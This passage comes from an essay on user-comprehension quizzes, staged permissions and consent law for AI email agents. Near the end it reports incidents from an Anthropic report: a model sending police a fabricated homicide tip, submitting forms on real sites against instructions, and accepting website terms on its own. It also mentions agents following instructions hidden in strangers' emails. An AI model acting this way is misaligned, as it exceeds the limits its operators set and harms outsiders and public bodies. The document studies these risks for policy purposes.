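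| Send replies to people the user already writes to | Checks the agent's record, and can disconnect it within a minute |
| Write to strangers and delete email | No further stage, but the user must keep a working backup |

Widening access after a certain number of tasks without a problem would be simpler, but it would rely on weak evidence about the user. If the agent made no mistakes in those tasks, the user had nothing to catch, so the record doesn't show whether they were checking.

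Another risk, described by UNECE, is that users' attention fades as a system proves reliable. If so, a user is least likely to notice a mistake after a long run of clean sessions, which would make that a bad time for a developer to reward the user with more access. ConLeash's method has a related weakness. It widens the agent's permissions each time the user approves something, so a user who approves by habit also widens the permissions without thinking about it.

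Planted errors help with both problems. A developer could occasionally put a harmless mistake in a summary or a draft and record whether the user catches it. Airport security scanners show staff fake images of weapons for much the same reason, since real weapons are so rare that staff stop expecting them. Judging a user takes more than a couple of planted errors. Someone who notices 60% of errors has a 36% chance of catching two out of two, but only about a 5% chance of catching at least nine out of ten. Users should know beforehand that the developer plants errors, and the developer must reveal each one before anyone acts on it.

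Access should also be able to shrink. If a user misses several planted errors in a row, the agent can go back to only drafting replies until the user starts catching errors again.

### An experiment that would settle it

None of the evidence so far compares otherwise similar people who did and did not have to take a quiz. An access programme could make this comparison quite easily, because it already controls who gets in and what they see.

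Every new user would read the same information about risks. The developer would then randomly assign half of them to take a quiz with feedback and the other half to go straight to the agent. During the experiment, everyone would get access, including people who failed the quiz. If the developer excluded those people, the quiz group would look safer even if the quiz had taught nobody anything, because the group would have lost its lowest scorers.

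The difference between the two groups shows whether taking the quiz makes people use the agent more safely. Because everyone is let in, the study can also compare people who passed the quiz with people who failed it, which shows whether the score identifies people who will use the agent badly. A gate is worth having only if the score can identify them, but a quiz without a gate could still be worthwhile for what it teaches.

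The developer should define an unsafe delegation before the experiment starts, so that nobody can adjust the definition to suit the results. For an email agent, an unsafe delegation could be giving permission to delete messages without a backup, or approving an action based on a stranger's instructions. Participants would work with a dummy inbox that gave them several opportunities to make these mistakes, and the main result would be the share of people in each group who made at least one unsafe delegation.

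The other outcome is how long people take to notice an error. At a random point, the agent would make a visible mistake, such as replying to the wrong person, and the software would time how long the user took to stop the agent or report the mistake. Some people would never notice, so an average time would be misleading, and it is better to compare the share of each group that noticed within, say, ten minutes. The developer should measure both outcomes in the first week and again after two or three months, because an effect that disappears as people get used to the agent would be of little use.

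The number of people needed depends on how large an effect the developer hopes to find. If 20% of users who do not take the quiz make an unsafe delegation, each group needs about 200 people for an 80% chance of detecting a fall to 10%, at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a fall to 15% takes about 900 in each. The Chrome pilot began with 1,000 testers, which would have been enough to detect a fall to about 13%.

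Carmakers could run a similar experiment with less effort. Tesla's cars, for example, already record when a driver ignores the road. The company could randomly assign new drivers either the current two questions or a longer quiz about the system's limits, then compare how many warnings each group received per 1,000 kilometres in the first and sixth months.

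## Responsibility, exclusion and people who never agreed

Even if a developer ran that experiment and found that people who take the quiz use the agent more safely, it would still have to decide whether to turn away those who fail, and whether a pass should count against a user when something goes wrong. Legal scholars have argued about similar questions in privacy law, where companies depend on consent that people often give without understanding what they are agreeing to.

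### The case for requiring a pass

*Defending Consent in Privacy Law* (Frischmann and Rajtmajer, 2026) proposes a legal standard called demonstrably informed consent. A company seeking someone's consent would have to produce reliable evidence that the person understood the most important terms.

Frischmann and Rajtmajer start from the idea that consent can permit a company to do what would otherwise be an intrusion, such as reading someone's email. They argue that consent should have this effect only if the person meant to agree and understood what they were agreeing to. They put the burden of proof on the company, which writes the terms and designs the consent screen. They think companies can meet this burden, because many already test people in online ethics courses and other training.

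The standard does not require people to understand every clause equally well. Ma and three colleagues, including Frischmann and Rajtmajer, put it into practice in their experiment on the children's app, and they explain that the terms that matter depend on the context. The developer of an email agent might have to show that a user knew the agent could follow instructions in a stranger's message, but not that the user remembered the refund policy.

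The encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent* explains why the standard should fall between a signature and complete understanding. Informed consent loses its moral significance if signing is enough, and nobody can give it if they must understand everything. Requiring users to pass a check on a handful of important facts falls between the two.

Other scholars doubt that consent is worth repairing. Lemley, in *Protecting Consumers in a Post-Consent World*, argues that relying on notice and consent has failed across contract law, not only in privacy. Solove (2024), in *Murky Consent*, treats much of the consent in privacy law as a fiction. An access programme still needs users' agreement, because somebody has to decide whether an agent may read a particular inbox. But these criticisms are a good reason not to make everything else depend on that agreement.

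### Blame after a pass

One objection is that proof of understanding may serve the company better than the user. *The Consent Burden in Consumer and Digital Markets* (Corren, 2023) argues that consent already moves burdens from firms to individuals, who have to gather the information, make the decision and bear the liability if it turns out badly. A record that the user passed a quiz on the risks could add to that liability. In US negligence cases, for example, a company can sometimes defend itself by showing that the injured person knew of a particular danger and chose to face it. A quiz result is much better evidence of that than a click. If Matt Robb had correctly answered a question about what "always allow" lets Muse do, Meta could have pointed to his answer after the agent gave out his address.

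An acknowledgement may protect a company less than it expects. According to Relias Media's *For legal protection, use informed consent process*, a signed form does not prove in court that a patient understood the risks. A company might not try to prove that users understood the risks if its terms make them responsible for what the agent does, as Meta's reportedly do. Whether a court would enforce such terms depends on the country and the kind of harm.

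Quiz results can also help the user. If a developer's records show that a user twice missed the question about deleting email, and the developer let the agent delete that user's email anyway, the developer can hardly claim it believed the user understood the risk.

A developer can answer much of the objection by treating a passed check as covering only the risks it asked about, in line with O'Neill's view of consent. It can write this limit into its terms and promise to use scores only to teach people and set permissions. US research rules are a precedent, since they do not let consent forms take away participants' legal claims.

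A quiz's questions often show whom it is meant to protect. Ma and colleagues note that the terms a company considers key are likely to depend partly on what it would later want to enforce. For example, the answer to Tesla's question about responsibility would be more useful in a dispute than while driving.

### Being informed under EU law

The EU's AI Act sets rules for informed consent from people who take part in real-world tests of high-risk AI systems, such as hiring software. Under Article 61, as adopted in 2024, the provider must give participants concise, clear and understandable information before they join. This includes the test's aims and conditions, how long they will take part, any inconvenience, and their right to refuse or leave without giving a reason. The provider must also tell them how to ask for the system's decisions to be reversed or disregarded. It must date and document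 their consent and give them a copy.

None of this includes proof that anyone understood. The text has to be understandable, and the documented consent is an acknowledgement. A provider could follow the article and still enrol someone who had misunderstood the information. Testing the text on a sample of people, as drug companies do with labels, would give sensible evidence that it is understandable, but would not show what each participant had understood.

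The GDPR, the EU's data protection law, has the same gap. Companies must be able to prove that people consented, but Ma and colleagues point out that this mainly means proving the act of consenting, not that people understood specific terms. A court ruling quoted in *Adtech and Real-Time Bidding under European Data Protection Law* (2025) goes further by requiring information that lets users easily work out the consequences of agreeing. But the company only has to make understanding possible, not check whether users understood.

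The AI Act keeps consent separate from liability. Under Article 60, the provider remains liable under existing EU and national law for damage caused during the test. Most email agents would fall outside these rules because they are not high-risk systems under the Act, but an access programme could adopt the same separation voluntarily.

### When the developer knows more

Blame should also depend on who could have known better. A developer usually knows far more than its users about how a system performs, and a quiz does not close that gap. In *When Life Gives You AI*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) tested how people choose AI systems when they know less than the seller. All 330 participants first had to pass a comprehension check by answering every question about the tutorial correctly.

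Each participant made 30 decisions about whether a skin image showed signs of cancer, whether to approve a loan, and whether a hotel review was genuine. They could make each decision themselves or hand it to one of ten simulated AIs. Good AIs were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Depending on the group, three, six or nine of the ten were bad, and nobody told participants how many.

Some people saw only the AIs' names, while others also saw an accuracy figure from testing. Every good AI had a high figure, but so did a third of the bad ones, which then failed in use because of poor training data. The two columns of chances in the table follow from the design, and the last two columns are results.

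| Bad AIs out of ten | Chance that a random AI is right | Chance that an AI with a high figure is right | Decisions given to an AI | Extra right answers in ten from seeing the figures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 68% | 81% | 60% | 1.2 |
| 6 | 45% | 65% | 48% | 0.8 |
| 9 | 23% | 34% | 33% | 0.3 (not significant) |

Erlei and colleagues expected people working alone to be right about 55% of the time. When there were nine bad AIs, most people should therefore have made every decision themselves, even if they could see the accuracy figures. They still delegated a third of their decisions to an AI, and learned little from the feedback after each decision. Seeing the accuracy figures did not change how often people used an AI, but it did help them pick a better one.

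Another 30 people, also facing nine bad AIs, saw the quality of each AI's data as well as its accuracy, so they could always identify the good one. They got about three more answers right in every ten than people who saw only names. But they used an AI for only 58% of their decisions, so they got about five fewer answers right out of 30 than they could have. Erlei and colleagues suggest that people may have been overconfident or preferred to stay in control.

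The experiment supports requiring developers to publish even incomplete figures. It also shows how a true figure can mislead when it comes from tests that poorly reflect ordinary use. A seller with a flattering score has a strong incentive to publish only that score. Disclosure rules should therefore specify which figures developers must give, and require them to state the test coverage beside any success rate. Erlei and colleagues recommend standard formats, with the information close to the point of decision rather than in a separate document.

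The AIs were simulations and a right answer earned only about ten pence, so these numbers would not apply to an email agent. Still, it would be unfair to put all the blame on a user who passed a quiz and then relied on a true but unrepresentative figure that the developer chose to publish.

### People a test would shut out

Another objection is that a gate keeps out people with less schooling, less time or a weaker command of the language. In the children's app experiment, 11.8% of parents with a high school education passed on their first attempt, compared with 32.1% of those with graduate degrees, although Ma and colleagues caution that the study was too small to compare such groups reliably. If the gap is real, a gate without retakes would admit parents with graduate degrees nearly three times as often as those with a high school education.

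A check on whether users understand the risks would turn away some people who have a lot to gain, such as someone who struggles with official letters and could use an agent to summarise them. The developer would lose out too, because if only confident readers with time to spare get in, it will find the failures those users run into and discover the others only after release.

However, a person who misunderstands an agent that can delete email is in more danger from it, and waiving the check would leave them in that danger. This is a strong reason to help them or limit what the agent can do, but a weaker reason to refuse them access altogether.

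There is some evidence that help works. Among the parents who failed and reviewed the material, those with high school or associate degrees passed the retake more often than those with bachelor's or graduate degrees. This suggests that a first score is a poor guide to who can learn, but the groups were small and left out everyone who passed the first time, so it doesn't show that a review closes the gap. Ma and colleagues propose giving everyone structured help at the start and keeping the second review for people who need it, which saves time for the rest. Someone who fails twice could have a teach-back call instead of a third quiz.

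Translating a quiz can change how difficult it is. A wrong answer that tempts English speakers may look absurd in Polish, which would make the Polish quiz easier, and a clumsy phrase could make it harder. The developer needs to pilot each version with speakers of that language. It should also check whether it has tested the agent in that language, because a failure rate measured on English email could mislead someone whose inbox is mostly in Polish, even if the translation is perfect.

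If the developer can grant narrower access, an applicant who fails the quiz loses less. The developer can withhold only the permission that the applicant has misunderstood, as it can with an organisation that fails an audit. The applicant can try that question again later, when they want the feature. But the developer should keep track of who stays on the limited version. If they are mostly people who took the quiz in a second language, the programme is still excluding them in a less visible way.

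### People outside the agreement

A user who passes the quiz can accept a risk to their own files, but not on behalf of other people, such as a sister whose messages are in the user's inbox or a stranger the agent contacts. Bougiakiotis (2026) makes a similar point about personal data in *The Case for Abolishing Consent in Data Privacy Law*, rejecting the assumption that a decision to share it mainly concerns the person sharing.

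Even expert users may fail to protect outsiders. On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by its models during tests and internal use. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the report's account of Claude Haiku 4.5, whose task was to invent and carry out example tasks on random webpages. The model came to a page about an unsolved homicide and sent the police an invented tip about "someone matching the description", though the website contained no description. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, enter personal data or submit anything destructive, but had not ruled out submitting forms.

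ITmedia's *「警察に虚偽情報を送信」 Claudeが“軽微な違反”をやりたい放題* describes other cases from the report. An unreleased model could not open a government application form prepared for a test, so it went to the real site and submitted the form there. In another test, Haiku 4.5 was told to fill in a form without sending it, but sent it because it wrongly expected a further confirmation page. Claude Mythos 5 needed data from a website that required users to accept its terms, and used an application on the site to accept them. Anyone who checked that acceptance later could not have learned from it whether a person had understood the terms.

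The staff who set up these tests knew more about Claude than any applicant could learn for a quiz, and they had considered harm carefully enough to list forbidden actions. Public bodies still received false submissions, though Anthropic judged the real-world effects to be minor. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic discloses rogue AI incident involving fake homicide tip to police*, the police said that the tip was flagged as spam and never reached investigators, but that safeguard was the police's own.

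Limits built into the software protect outsiders better than instructions do. Southern (2026) reports in *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* that Anthropic has cut live web access for its internal evaluations. An email agent needs outside access to be useful, but its developer can still block it from submitting forms or writing to new addresses without approval. Kok Tin Gan, a cybersecurity executive quoted by PBS, likewise stresses what authority agents have and which of their actions need approval. Approval given out of habit, however, would do little to protect outsiders or the user.

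Outsiders also need to find out quickly what happened. The false tip was dated 18 July. Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September, according to the US Federal Trade Commission, and told the police on 8 October. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting it unacceptable. A developer could shorten such delays by monitoring what its agents send. It could also have them identify themselves as AI and give a contact address, so that recipients can report problems. Outside investigators can look for incidents that nobody has reported. After earlier incidents, Anthropic gave METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, wide access to transcripts and staff.

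Checking users' understanding still helps protect outsiders. A driving test protects pedestrians who never agreed to the risk, and an access programme can ask users which other people's information the agent can reach. But a driving licence doesn't establish that pedestrians consent, and most countries also require drivers to carry insurance for the people they might injure. A developer could promise to compensate outsiders harmed by its agent, and recover the money from any user who caused the harm deliberately. The person harmed would then not have to prove what the user had understood.
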